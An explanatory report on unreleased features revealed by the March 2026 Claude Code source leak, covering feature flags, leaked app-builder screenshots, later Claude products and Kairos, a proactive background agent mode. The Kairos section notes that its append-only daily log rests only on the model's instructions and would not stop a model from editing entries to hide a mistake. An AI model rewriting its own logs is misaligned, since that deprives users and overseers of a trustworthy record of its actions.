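# Unreleased Anthropic features found in the March 2026 Claude Code leak

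## The leak and how unfinished features appear in published code

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, sells a programming agent called Claude Code. A user describes a task in a terminal, a desktop app or a browser, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry it out. The language model runs on Anthropic's servers. A program on the user's machine, which engineers call a harness, sends the model its instructions, gives it tools and limits what it may do with them. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the harness's readable source code public.

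Through April, programmers, newsletter writers and journalists searched the code for features that Anthropic had not announced. They found, among other things, an agent that keeps working when nobody is typing, a process that tidies Claude's saved memory, and a virtual pet. That month they also listed screenshots of an app maker and complaints that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had changed, although neither came from the code.

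### The release of version 2.1.88

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Version 2.1.88 included a source map that should not have been published. *I Analyzed All 512,000 Lines of Claude Code's Leaked Source* (Vibehackers, 2026) gives the file's size as 59.8 MB and counts 1,906 source files exposed through it. Most accounts date the release to 31 March, but *Inside Claude Code*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives 30 March.

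Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the map and posted about it on X on 31 March. Within hours other people had put the code on GitHub, where users copied it more than 50,000 times, according to Engadget's *Claude Code leak suggests Anthropic is working on a 'Proactive' mode*. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a takedown notice, which GitHub applied far too broadly, to a network of 8,100 repositories. A day later, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except one repository and 96 listed copies of it.

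Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quoted a spokesperson who called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. ITPro reported in *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step in the release process and said his team had since improved the automation.

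Some people instead suspected a known bug in Bun, the tool that Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, but Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a part of Bun that Claude Code does not use. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, suggested to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Nolan also notes that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

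The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, which are the numbers that make up the model, or the software on Anthropic's servers. Without the server software, there is a limit to what the code can prove. For example, one function that Vibehackers quoted adds the words "fake_tools" to requests, apparently so that the server will mix non-existent tools into the traffic and spoil it for anyone training a rival model on it. The leaked code shows only the request, so what the server does with it is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

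### Why a source map shows what the program lacks

Before publishing a program like Claude Code, a company runs a build that combines the many source files into a few compact ones, strips out comments and shortens names. People can barely read the resulting files. If the program crashes, the error report may point to column 48,000 of line 1. A source map links each position in the compact file to a line in the original code, so developers can find the error.

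*Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* (Kuberwastaken, 2026) describes a source map as a plain structured text file containing a list of the original file names and a long coded table of positions. If a developer turns on the optional `sourcesContent` field, the source map also contains the complete text of every listed file, including comments.

The order of events in the build explains the rest:

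1. Anthropic's engineers write a new feature into the same files as everything else and wrap it in a test, such as `feature('KAIROS')`. (Kairos is the code's name for the agent that keeps running.)
2. When Bun builds the public version, it replaces that test with the plain value "false".
3. Bun then sees that the code inside the test can never run, and deletes it from the output.
4. For the source map, however, it copies the original files as they stood before steps 2 and 3.

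The deletion removes a feature's code from the program but not from the source map. Kairos was missing from the program in version 2.1.88, so users could not turn it on, but they could open the source map and read the lines that would have started it.

Accounts differ on where the text was stored. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, Kuberwastaken describes the text as being inside the map, and Vibehackers gives both versions. The difference is unimportant for most purposes, but it could matter for the largest features, because a map normally lists only the files that the build used. A file that was entirely behind a switched-off test can therefore be missing from the map, leaving only the code elsewhere that would have called it. An archive of the whole project would include such files.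 *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, the fullest published account of the tests, reconstructs Kairos largely from such calls in the main program.

### Three kinds of gate

Programmers call such a test a feature flag, or gate. Claude Code has three kinds, and much of the confusion in April came from treating them as the same.

The `feature('KAIROS')` test is a compile-time flag, which means Bun sets its value when it builds the program. Anthropic can build several versions from the same files, with different flags turned on in each. For example, according to a comment in the voice-input code, that code is reachable only in builds for Anthropic's staff. A reader can infer from a compile-time flag that someone at Anthropic at least began writing the feature, and that customers could not get it without installing a new release. The flag does not give a date or show whether the feature works.

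*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* counts how often each flag appears in the code. `KAIROS` comes first with 154 mentions, which suggests a feature integrated throughout the program rather than a brief experiment. But the chapter notes that a high count may only mean a long, slow integration. Its tables list 36 flags with just one or two mentions (its summary says 42), and most of those look like prototypes or simple switches.

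With a runtime flag, the feature's code is already in the program on the customer's machine, and the program checks with Anthropic's servers whether to use it. The names of these flags begin with `tengu_`, after Tengu, the internal name for Claude Code. For example, `tengu_onyx_plover` controls autoDream, the process that tidies memory files, according to *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). Anthropic can turn such a feature on overnight, for everyone or for a small share of users, without publishing a new version.

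A runtime flag, whose actual setting is held on Anthropic's server, is better evidence than a compile-time flag that a feature is close to use. Some customers may already have the feature while others do not, so "unreleased" is an imprecise label. The leaked code does not show who has it, because it contains only the fallback value the program uses when it has no setting from the server.

The `tengu_` prefix also does not reliably indicate a new feature. `tengu_penguins_off` is an emergency switch for fast mode, which customers already had, and many other `tengu_` names are labels for usage statistics. People could also find the runtime flags without the leak. When treexs wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the exposed roadmap was the big loss for Anthropic, one user replied that Claude could find all these flags in the installed program, and another that people had long been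 forcing them on in modified copies. Both replies must be about runtime flags, because the installed program does not contain code behind a switched-off compile-time flag.

The last kind is the staff-only check, which tests whether the user type is "ant", short for Anthropic. One such check restricts ConfigTool, which changes Claude Code's settings while it runs. Bun also strips this code from public builds. A staff-only check is good evidence that a feature works inside the company, since employees presumably use it, but it doesn't show whether outsiders will ever get the feature. Kuberwastaken found a comment that reads "un-gate once validated on external via A/B", meaning that staff had the change first and that Anthropic would release it more widely after a comparison test on customers. But undercover mode, which keeps Anthropic's secrets out of its employees' contributions to public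 projects, would be of no use to anyone else.

A single feature can have several gates. The fake-tools request, for example, requires a compile-time flag, a runtime flag and a couple of other conditions. Even careful accounts can confuse compile-time and runtime checks. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* correctly explains that Bun resolves `feature()` at build time, but later describes the function as fetching its value while the program runs. The code it quotes matches the first description.

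### The count of 44

Many April articles gave the number of hidden features as 44. Dominguez (2026) used the figure on the day of the leak in *Anthropic just leaked Claude Code's entire source code*, under the headline "44 hidden features. 20 unshipped." It is unclear who first counted them, and sources differed on what the number meant. Dominguez's headline implies that more than half of the features had already shipped, but the text below it describes 44 flags for features that were built but not yet shipped. Vibehackers described them as compile-time flags for unreleased capabilities, while claudefa.st reported 44 flags covering more than 20 unshipped features. daily.dev's *Inside Claude Code's leaked source* later referred to 44 features in its headline.

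If 44 was meant to count compile-time flags, it is too low. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* lists 89 by name, and *Claude Code's Secret Features* also counts 89, plus more than 500 runtime flags and at least 291 staff-only checks. A modified copy of Claude Code was advertised as unlocking 54 experimental flags. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* reported over 60 flags, all with names starting with "Tengu", so that total must refer to runtime flags and covers only a small part of them.

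The figure of 44 unreleased features is probably too high. Six of the 89 compile-time flags begin with `KAIROS` and control parts of one mode. Two others, `IS_LIBC_GLIBC` and `IS_LIBC_MUSL`, only identify which version of a standard Linux library the program is running on, and several more turn on logging or performance measurements for engineers. Customers will not see those announced as features. *Claude Code's Secret Features* puts the number of major hidden systems at 24 or more, which is close to the "20 unshipped" in Dominguez's headline. Twenty-odd is a reasonable figure for substantial unreleased features, and 44 is probably someone's partial count of flags.

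### Where the April claims came from

Most people learned of these finds second-hand. Engadget, for example, traced reports of a "Proactive" mode and of cryptocurrency payments by AI agents to posts on X by Alex Finn, the founder of an AI startup. The press learned of the pet through a Reddit post. Some of the longer catalogues were compiled with help from AI. The Algorithmic Bridge used Claude itself to go through the code. Some reports contained mistakes even where the code is unambiguous. Kuberwastaken, for instance, published a list of the pet's species that does not match the one in the source.

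| Claim | Origin | Gate, or other basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos, an agent that keeps running | Leaked code | Compile-time flags `KAIROS` and `PROACTIVE` |
| autoDream, which tidies saved memory | Leaked code | Runtime flag `tengu_onyx_plover` |
| Ultraplan and coordinator mode, which split work between sessions | Leaked code | Compile-time flags `ULTRAPLAN` and `COORDINATOR_MODE` |
| Buddy, a pet in the terminal | Leaked code | Compile-time flag `BUDDY` |
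| Voice input | Leaked code | Compile-time flag `VOICE_MODE` |
| Cryptocurrency payments by agents | Leaked code, according to Finn | Posts on X, which Engadget repeated as a claim |
| Undercover mode | Leaked code | Staff-only check |
| A model with the codename Capybara | Leaked code | Also in a draft Anthropic blog post that Fortune had obtained days earlier |
| "Claude Builder", an app maker | Screenshots | Images posted on X on 12 April |
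| Opus 4.6 had changed | Mainly users' reports | Complaints about the model's behaviour |

### Built, finished and released

A flag set to "false" doesn't show whether the feature behind it is ready, half done or abandoned. Wes Roth made the strongest claim about the flags, writing in the newsletter Natural20 that the code behind them was complete and running, and that Anthropic was only deciding when to release it. *Inside Claude Code* interprets the same "false" values as a sign of work in progress. Some of the code may well have been running inside the company, but Roth's own list includes 18 commands that exist only as disabled stubs, or placeholders, which makes it unlikely that everything was finished.

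The closest thing to a company view is in Axios, which attributes to an Anthropic spokesperson the statement that the code held dozens of flags for capabilities that "appear fully built but haven't shipped". This is weak support for Roth's version, because the sentence is Axios' paraphrase and "appear" is an odd word for a company to use about its own product. One of the three examples Axios then gives, controlling Claude Code from a phone or another browser, had already been released.

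Engadget was more cautious, noting that plans change and that a company may never ship a feature it has already written code for. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* compared Claude Code version 2.1.88 with 2.1.91 and found that two flags for a new way of parsing terminal commands had been removed, and the experiment had apparently been dropped too. Between the same two versions, auto mode, in which a classifier decides which of the agent's actions need the user's approval, became public. Its flag appeared 107 times in the leaked code, while the two removed flags appeared eight times in total. This fits the idea that features with heavily used flags are more likely to be released, though three flags are very little evidence.

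## The app builder shown in leaked screenshots

The app builder that April's roundups listed among the Claude Code finds came from screenshots posted on X, not from the leaked code. On 12 April 2026, the user @hysteresis_x posted images of what looked like a new screen in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for building complete web applications from a written description. Sherry (2026), in *Anthropic May Be About to Drop a Vibe-Coding Feature*, quotes the user calling it a "lovable-like feature". Lovable is a European company whose product lets people with no training build websites and apps by describing them, a practice programmers call vibe coding.

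PiunikaWeb reported that the original post of the images had 1.4 million views, and that total views reached about 5.1 million after another account, @marmaduke091, shared them. Neither Sherry nor PiunikaWeb explains how @hysteresis_x got the images. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Sherry asked for comment.

### From screenshots to "Claude Builder"

By 13 April, people on X were describing the images as something Anthropic had leaked, and news sites followed on 14 April. The feature had no known name at that point, and some people took the most prominent text in the images, the slogan "let's ship something great", for its name. The label "Claude Builder" appears in a Geeky Gadgets article that summarizes a video from the channel Universe of AI. The article also covers benchmark scores for Anthropic's Mythos model and complaints that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and describes them all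 as recent leaks.

A reader of such a roundup could easily conclude that everything in it came from the Claude Code source. *Leaked screenshots reveal Anthropic’s secret full-stack app builder* (Gülen, 2026) separates the builder from Claude Code, but it also mentions the source leak as a recent setback and dates it to March 2023, almost two years before Claude Code came out.

Some writers also treated the builder as confirmed. AI For Business' *Claude Is Coming After Lovable And Other Vibe-Coding Tools* acknowledged that Anthropic had announced nothing, but said that an engineering post of 24 March described the architecture behind the feature. Even if that post explains how to make Claude build whole applications, it would show only that Anthropic was working on the technique.

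### No trace in the leaked code

No published analysis of the Claude Code source appears to have found the builder. The most relevant search is in *Claude Code's Leak*, where Ong and Vikati searched the code for the name of every outside company and found more than 120. An app builder needs a database and hosting for its users' apps, so if Anthropic had put one in this program and rented those services, the suppliers' names might well have turned up.

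Some likely suppliers appear in the code, but for other reasons. Supabase, a database service, has 15 entries on a list of tools whose output Claude Code shortens on screen. Those entries affect only users who have connected Supabase themselves. Vercel, Netlify, Render and Replit, which all run other people's apps, appear in a function that detects where Claude Code is running. If it finds a setting called `REPL_ID`, for instance, it records that the user is working inside Replit. Ong and Vikati classify this function as telemetry, meaning usage statistics for Anthropic, and nothing in the function would publish an app.

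The builder's absence from the leaked code is only weak evidence against it. The screenshots show the Claude chat app, a separate product whose code did not leak, and most of a hosted builder would run on Anthropic's servers anyway. The screenshots are therefore the only evidence for the builder, and the leaked code has no flag that would indicate how far along it was.

### What the images showed

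The opening screen had the slogan, an ordinary chat box and an animated version of Claw'd, Anthropic's mascot. The user could describe an app or start from a template. DEV Community's *Anthropic Is Building a Full-Stack App Builder Inside Claude* lists templates for chatbots, games, photo albums and landing pages. It also reports that users could choose a model and that the builder ran on Opus 4.6, then the newest Opus model.

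While Claude prepared the app, the user could play a pixel-art dinosaur game like the one Google's Chrome browser offers when the internet connection fails. The app then appeared in a live preview beside the conversation, and a publish button would put the finished app online. AI For Business describes one image in which Claude had made a working retro-style game from a single prompt, and Sherry mentions another with an analytics dashboard.

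A menu called "Recipes" offered ready-made next steps. AI For Business gives six:

- taking a screenshot of the preview to check it
- looking for security holes
- trying out different designs
- adding a dark mode
- setting up sign-in
- connecting a database

Clicking a recipe would probably send Claude a stored instruction. "Set up sign-in", for example, could stand for several paragraphs about accounts and passwords that a beginner would not know to write. The first recipe suggests that Claude could look at a picture of the running app and compare it with the request. This would be useful for finding mistakes that don't cause errors when the code runs, such as a button that users can't see.

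The project settings had sections for security, the website, a database, storage, authentication (sign-in), users, secrets and logs. AI For Business concluded from these that the builder had a real backend. PiunikaWeb advised readers to treat the images skeptically, but thought them too detailed to dismiss as an early concept. The detail is good evidence that somebody had designed the interface thoroughly, but much weaker evidence of working servers, since a designer can add a menu item called "Database" before any database exists. By 2026 an outsider with a coding agent could also have made convincing fake screenshots in an afternoon, although nobody seems to have shown that these were fake.

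### What a full-stack app needs

Most of the reports called the builder "full-stack", meaning that it makes both the frontend and the backend of a web app. The frontend runs in the visitor's browser and displays the pages. The backend runs on a server and handles everything that visitors must share or must not see. Anthropic's *Base44*, a listing for another company's app builder, describes a full-stack project as having data models, backend logic and a working user interface. A data model defines what the app stores, such as facts about each customer.

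Suppose the neighbors on a street want an app for lending tools. Ana opens the page, sees that the drill is free on Saturday and presses "Reserve". Her browser sends the request to a server, which checks who she is and searches the database for conflicting reservations. If there are none, the server saves hers and sends her browser a confirmation to display. When Ben opens the page a minute later, his browser loads the data from the same server and shows the drill as taken.

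Without a backend, the page could look the same and Ana could still press the button, but her reservation would exist only in her browser. Ben would see the drill listed as available, and they would both turn up for it on Saturday.

The images show only the names of the settings. The table below gives what each would normally involve for the tool-lending app.

| Panel | Use in the tool-lending app | What it needs behind it |
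|---|---|---|
| Website | The address that neighbours open | A server that is always on, a domain name and an encrypted connection |
| Database | Lists of tools and reservations | A database server with backups, and a rule that accepts only one reservation if Ana and Ben press the button together |
| Storage | Photos of the tools | Space for large files and control over who can open them |
| Authentication | Signing in by email or with a Google account | Safe handling of passwords, reset emails and a way to recognize a returning visitor |
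| Users | A member list from which the organizer can remove someone | Account records, with different powers for members and organizers |
| Secrets | The key to a paid service that emails reminders | An encrypted store that the server can read and browsers cannot |
| Logs | A record that Friday's reminders failed | Software that collects errors from the running app and keeps them for a while |
| Security | A warning that any visitor can download members' phone numbers | A scanner that checks the code and the database's access rules |

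Beginners often mishandle secrets. If Claude put the email key in the frontend, the app would still work, but any visitor could find the key with the browser's developer tools and send thousands of messages at the organizer's expense.

Claude could already write the code for all this in April. To run it, Anthropic would also have had to keep users' apps online after their makers stopped paying attention to them, store personal data about people who had never heard of Anthropic, and deal with anyone who used the builder to publish a fake bank website. It could have rented much of the infrastructure. Lovable, for example, relies on Supabase, according to MindStudio's *Is Anthropic Building a Lovable or Replit Competitor?*. The descriptions of the screenshots don't indicate whether Anthropic planned to rent it or build its own.

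### What artifacts could already do

Claude users could already make small apps as artifacts, without the builder. An artifact is a document, web page or program that Claude creates in a conversation and displays in a separate panel. MindStudio reports that users had made over 500 million of them.

Anthropic's *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (July 2025) introduced artifacts that can send requests to Claude. Someone could make a tutoring app, for instance, and share it through a link without having to deploy it separately. Visitors sign in with their own Claude accounts, and the app's requests count against their plans, so the maker pays nothing for their use.

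At that time, Anthropic said artifacts could not call outside services, store anything permanently, or exchange anything but text with the model. Under those limits, a tool-lending app built as an artifact would have a good-looking page and perhaps a chatbot that recommends a drill bit, but it could not save reservations.

Anthropic may have relaxed some of these limits by April 2026. MindStudio, writing that month or later, still described artifacts as unable to keep data and unsuited to anything that needed a database, a sign-in system or its own web address. MindStudio sells a rival builder, Remy, and discusses it at length in the same article, so it had a reason to overstate artifacts' limits. Still, in broad terms, artifacts gave people a frontend, a link and access to Claude, while the builder in the screenshots was meant to provide a shared database and accounts for the app's own users.

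Claude Code could build the missing parts, but its users had to find a host, set up the database and understand enough to fix what broke. The builder would have offered roughly Claude Code's abilities to people who did not want to do any of that.

### Lovable, Bolt and Replit

The companies with the most to lose from an Anthropic app builder were already large. According to Gülen, Lovable raised $330 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion in December 2025, a month after reporting $200 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 100,000 new projects a day. Sherry points out that Lovable, Bolt and Replit had grown largely by using Claude models in their products. The screenshots suggested that Anthropic, their supplier, might become their competitor.

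Price was one reason for Lovable to worry. AI For Business put Lovable's cheapest plan at about $25 a month and noted that many of its customers also paid for Claude. If Claude included an app builder, they could cancel Lovable. Anthropic would also get the model at cost, while Lovable pays Anthropic's prices. Gülen reports that Elena Verna, Lovable's head of growth, considered large AI companies a greater threat than smaller rivals.

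In a post on X described by PiunikaWeb, Ben Vinegar compared Anthropic to Amazon, which sells its own versions of popular goods under the Amazon Basics brand. He thought Anthropic could use data about activity on its platform to choose which products to copy. This is possible, but Lovable had published its revenue, so Anthropic hardly needed private data to notice the company.

Other commenters worried that Anthropic would cut off the API, the paid connection through which these companies use Claude. Losing their main component would be harder to survive than competing with a cheaper product. This worry also had the least evidence, as PiunikaWeb found it in replies to the screenshots and mentions no sign that Anthropic planned to restrict access.

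The first argument that the app builder was not a threat is that Anthropic already did business with companies that make similar products. Lovable and Replit were two of the six launch partners when Anthropic opened the Claude Marketplace, a shop for other companies' Claude-based products, in March 2026. The partnership shows only that Anthropic had something to lose by competing. MindStudio argues that a company does not partner with its competitors this way, but platform companies such as Amazon do so all the time. Every app that someone builds with Lovable's Claude-based features brings Anthropic revenue, and Lovable pays for the advertising, customer support and hosting.

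MindStudio thought it moderately likely that Anthropic would build a full app builder, but more likely that in the short term Anthropic would continue to supply the models behind other companies' app builders.

Bolt's chief executive, Eric Simons, had the calmest public response, writing on X that he had expected this since Bolt launched in October 2024. He called the market a "growing pie" but said the easy wins were over, and that companies would do best by focusing on particular kinds of work and not raising too much money. Bolt used models from several suppliers, open models and some of its own, so it could have coped better than most if Anthropic had turned hostile. According to Sherry, the heads of Lovable and Replit did not mention the images publicly.

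A builder inside Claude could plausibly have taken beginners away from Lovable, especially those making one small app. It seems less likely to have taken companies that already ran their apps there, because moving a live database and its users is tedious and risky.

### The desktop redesign of 14 April

@hysteresis_x had also described a change to Claude Code's desktop app. According to PiunikaWeb, a single interface would let users work on several code repositories in one session, with agents handling tasks across all of them. A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes.

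The predicted redesign of the desktop app came out on 14 April, two days after the post, according to Anthropic. *Redesigning Claude Code on desktop for parallel agents* describes a sidebar for managing several sessions, panels the user can rearrange, and a built-in terminal and file editor. Its example is a developer who starts a code reorganization in one repository, a bug fix in another and test-writing in a third, then checks on each as results arrive.

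That differs slightly from the leaked description. In Anthropic's example, each task has its own session, and the developer keeps track of them all. If one session covered several repositories, as the leak described, a single agent could change a server in one repository and the phone app that depends on it in another, and make sure they still work together. Either @hysteresis_x or the people reporting the post may have read too much into a picture of adjacent sessions.

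The release makes the builder images somewhat more believable, because the same account had been broadly right about another unannounced interface. But that account was not the only source for the interface. VibecodedThis's *Leaked Screenshots Reveal Claude's New Desktop App* describes images credited to another account, @testingcatalog, of a desktop app internally named Epitaxy, with session management and tabs for several repositories. So someone could have known about the redesign without access to Anthropic's unreleased products.

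### Claude Design

Several people expected the builder within days. Enterprise DNA, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Anthropic would launch both Opus 4.7 and the app builder that week. AI For Business said the general expectation was "weeks, not months".

Half of the first forecast was right. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the launch of Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Claude Design on 17 April. Claude Design makes designs, prototypes, slides and one-page documents. Quartz reported that it was available to Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers as a research preview, Anthropic's label for an early test release.

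Claude Design was easy to mistake for the product in the screenshots. Users first saw a sidebar with the words "Let's prototype" and a chat box, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026). They could also upload a sketch of what they wanted. Some reports of an imminent app builder may have been about this tool.

A prototype, however, is only a model of an app. Appwrite, a company that sells backend services, explains that when a design is ready, Claude Design bundles its components, styles and images for Claude Code, which then has to build the working app. Users can also export the design to Canva or as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or a web page. Lovable, by contrast, delivers an app that already has a backend, sign-in and a public web address. For the tool-lending app, Claude Design could produce every screen, including the "Reserved"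 message, but somebody would still need to create the database that records the reservations.

### Artifacts from September to November

Anthropic then moved the design tool into the rest of Claude. From 16 September, users could ask for a design, a slide deck or a document in any conversation, including in Claude Code, and edit it there with Claude or by hand. These artifacts were available on every plan, including the free one, but the new tools were still in beta for Enterprise customers.

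Anthropic released test versions of Claude Dashboards and Claude Motion on 8 October, when Design, Slides and Docs left beta (Anthropic, *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude*, 2026). It added spreadsheets and whiteboards on 10 November (Anthropic, *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors*, 2026). Most of these artifact types are more like office software than like Lovable.

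The closest release to an app maker came on 24 November, when Anthropic launched a beta feature that let users install artifacts as apps on Mac and Windows. Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) explains that an installed artifact has its own icon and window and updates automatically when someone edits the original. It can use Claude and the user's connectors, which are links to services such as email and calendars, so Anthropic had lifted at least some of the July 2025 limit on outside services.

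An installed app starts with only the permissions it would have in a browser. The user can then let it use certain features of the computer, such as notifications and global keyboard shortcuts. The highest level, full computer access, lets an app run programs and read, change or delete files without asking each time. Anthropic says that Claude asks for permission again after every update, even one the user made. But the company also says that if part of an app comes from another website, that part can change without a new request.

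Anthropic's staff had used the feature to make an image editor, a file manager, a tool that sorts files into folders, a terminal and a performance monitor. Each of these mainly serves one person at one computer. The April images instead showed a way to publish an app that people sign up for and that has to store their data. With an installed artifact, Ana could have a tool-lending program on her desktop that reminds her to return the drill. But the announcement mentions no shared database where Ben could see her reservation, and no sign-in system for the street's members.

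### Claude Ship

On 23 November, the day before installable artifacts arrived, Anthropic released a beta product called Claude Ship. It is a different product from the app builder in the screenshots. Its name recalls the phrase "let's ship something great", but programmers use "ship" for releasing any software.

Claude Ship is for teams that already have code. Programmers propose changes to a shared project by opening a pull request, which colleagues check before adding the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three agents that handle this process. Code Review, which was already on general release, looks for mistakes. PR Steward fixes failed tests, conflicts with other people's changes and problems that reviewers raise. Claude Approvals then uses rules the team writes in a file to decide whether the change can go ahead without a person's approval.

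None of them starts a new app from a description, and Claude Ship has no templates, user accounts or hosting. Someone building the tool-lending app would have no use for it until they had a working project, and it would be more useful if they also had colleagues.

### No hosted builder by December

As of early December 2026, Anthropic had not released an app builder with its own hosting, a database and sign-in for an app's users, like the one in the screenshots. Its release notes up to 6 November list no such product. The product menu on its website in late November included Claude Ship but no app builder, and news coverage up to early December reported none.

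Customers could get most of the same functions from other companies while working in Claude. Anthropic's *Netlify Enterprise*, a listing in the Claude Marketplace, offers a way to send apps from Claude Code or artifacts straight to Netlify, which hosts them and supplies the user accounts, data storage and backend code. Businesses that have already committed to spend money with Anthropic can put some of it towards the service. Vercel, another hosting company, is also in the marketplace.

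People who do not want to deal with a hosting company can use Base44's connector to create and edit an app from a Claude conversation and ask questions about its data. Anthropic's *App building platform*, the marketplace listing for Lovable, advertises a similar connection for turning an idea into a deployed app. So a person could have described the tool-lending app to Claude in December and gotten a working website, but Base44 or Lovable would have built and run it.

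This arrangement fits MindStudio's guess that Anthropic would remain the underlying supplier, at least for 2026, but it doesn't show what happened to the builder. Anthropic may have abandoned it, postponed it or reused parts of it in artifacts, or the screenshots may have shown an experiment the company never intended to sell.

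## Kairos, an agent that keeps running

Kairos, Greek for "the right moment", is a mode of Claude Code in which the agent keeps running after the user stops typing. From time to time it checks whether there is anything useful to do, and if there is, it starts without waiting for a request. Ordinary Claude Code carries out each request and then waits for the user to write again, but in Kairos the program sends the next message itself.

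Kairos, unlike the app builder, was in the leaked code, and Anthropic came close to confirming it. On 31 March, Axios listed a "persistent assistant" that runs in the background among the unshipped features, citing a company spokesperson.

Two compile-time flags, `PROACTIVE` and `KAIROS`, control the mode. Either one loads the repeating loop, according to *Kairos*, a file-by-file map of the code. The `KAIROS` flag also adds a daily log, a different way of reporting to the user and extra tools. Anthropic could have released the loop without these additions, though many accounts in April described the two as one feature.

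### The tick loop

The instruction that governs the loop leaked in full, and *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)* reproduces it. Together with the surrounding code, it gives this cycle:

1. The program sends the model a short message called a tick, which contains the user's local time.
2. The model decides whether there is useful work to do.
3. If there is, the model does it with Claude Code's usual tools.
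4. It adds what it noticed, decided and did to a log for that day.
5. It calls a tool named Sleep and waits.

A tick gives Claude the current time, so it can tell day from night, but no task. According to the instructions, a tick means "you're awake, what now?" If nothing needs doing, Claude must call Sleep immediately. It may not reply that it is still waiting, because that would cost money without informing the user.

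On the first tick, however, Claude has to greet the user, ask what they would like to work on, and leave the code alone until they answer. Neither *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, nor *Proactive Mode (KAIROS)*, from Claude Code Internals, mentions this rule, and both make the mode sound more independent than it was.

The instruction from the second tick on is for Claude to read, search and test without asking, change code, and commit the changes (save them to the project's history) at a good stopping point. If two approaches seem equally reasonable, Claude should "pick one and go". It should not repeat a question that the user has ignored.

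The program can also tell Claude whether the terminal window is in focus. Claude should be more collaborative when it is, and otherwise assume the user is away and act more freely. This test is crude, since a programmer reading documentation in a browser is still at the desk.

The user's messages come first because the program sends a tick only when no other message is waiting. Users can also interrupt Sleep at any time, according to the tool's description preserved in *ai-agent 0.88.0*, a software library based on the leaked code.

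### How often the ticks came

Analysts disagree about how often the ticks came. Engineer's Codex says every few seconds, others say every five minutes, and Kuberwastaken mentions only a regular interval. Each tick wakes the model with a request that somebody has to pay for. Over an eight-hour night, a tick every five seconds would mean 5,760 requests, compared with 96 for a tick every five minutes.

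Neither figure is in the instruction, which leaves the timing largely to Claude. It should sleep longer when it is waiting for something slow and less when it is busy. The instruction also covers the prompt cache, a processed copy of the conversation that Anthropic's servers keep for five minutes after the last request. A request made within that time is cheap. Sleeping for an hour means fewer requests, but the next one costs more because the server has to process the whole conversation again. The five-minute figure for ticks may be a misreading of this passage.

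"Every few seconds" could be right for an agent in the middle of a job, but it is unlikely for an idle one because, to save money, the instruction forbids even a one-line status message. The module that turned the loop on and off was not in the leak, so it may have contained a fixed interval.

### The 15-second limit

Kairos was supposed to avoid holding up the user for more than 15 seconds. Kuberwastaken calls this a "blocking budget" and says Kairos deferred any action that would exceed it. *Claude Code Source Leak* instead describes "auto-backgrounding of blocking tasks", which means the program moves a slow command into the background and lets it continue.

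The second description is more plausible. To defer long commands, Claude would have to guess how long each one would take, while moving a command after 15 seconds requires only a timer. Deferral would also make the mode nearly useless for programming, because many projects have tests that run for minutes and would take just as long after the next tick.

Kairos also always ran subagents in the background. According to the map, several overdue scheduled jobs would otherwise run one after another, and the user's input would have to wait until the last one finished.

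So the limit is about the user's waiting time. It does not restrict how long Claude may work or how much it may change.

### The daily log and short answers

Claude Code normally keeps an index of its memories in a file called `MEMORY.md` and updates it as it works. Kairos instead starts a new file each day, such as `logs/2026/03/2026-03-31.md`, and only adds to the end of it. At night, the `/dream` command sorts the logs into topic files and rebuilds the index. This process is closely related to autoDream, which tidies saved memory.

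The evidence does not establish Engineer's Codex's conclusion that the agent "cannot erase its own history". The log is an ordinary text file on a machine where Claude can edit files and run commands, and none of the detailed accounts identifies a technical restriction that would stop it from changing past entries. "Append-only" may be only a rule in the model's instructions. Such a rule would help a user reconstruct an honest mistake, but it would be poor protection against a model trying to hide one.

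Kairos also has a short-answer mode called Brief, in which the program hides the model's ordinary text and Claude has to call a tool named SendUserMessage to show the user anything. Otherwise, an agent that commented on every tick could fill the terminal overnight. Anthropic could turn Brief off from its servers, and the program would detect the change within five minutes, when it next checked the flag. *KAIROS*, another guide to the code, lists a "5-minute refresh cycle" as part of the Brief display, but this is probably the flag check, which the user wouldn't see.

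Kuberwastaken and Engineer's Codex both list three tools as exclusive to Kairos:

| Tool | Purpose | Compile-time flags |
|---|---|---|
| SendUserFile | Sends the user a file, such as a report the agent has written | `KAIROS` |
| PushNotification | Alerts the user when they are away from the terminal | `KAIROS`, `KAIROS_PUSH_NOTIFICATION` |
| SubscribePR | Follows a pull request and passes on news about it | `KAIROS_GITHUB_WEBHOOKS` |

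Only SendUserFile is exclusive to Kairos. The other two have their own flags, which would have made them easier to release separately.

Users could also write to the running agent through Slack, Discord, Telegram or text message, which are called "channels" in the code. A message from a channel would wake Claude from Sleep within a second.

### The missing modules

Much of Kairos leaked as readable code, including the instruction, the lines that send ticks, the log's file paths, the scheduler and the channel system. But the map labels five modules "build artifact", meaning that the rest of the program loads them but their source was missing. One turned the loop on and off, another checked whether an account was allowed to use Kairos, and two found and listed running sessions.

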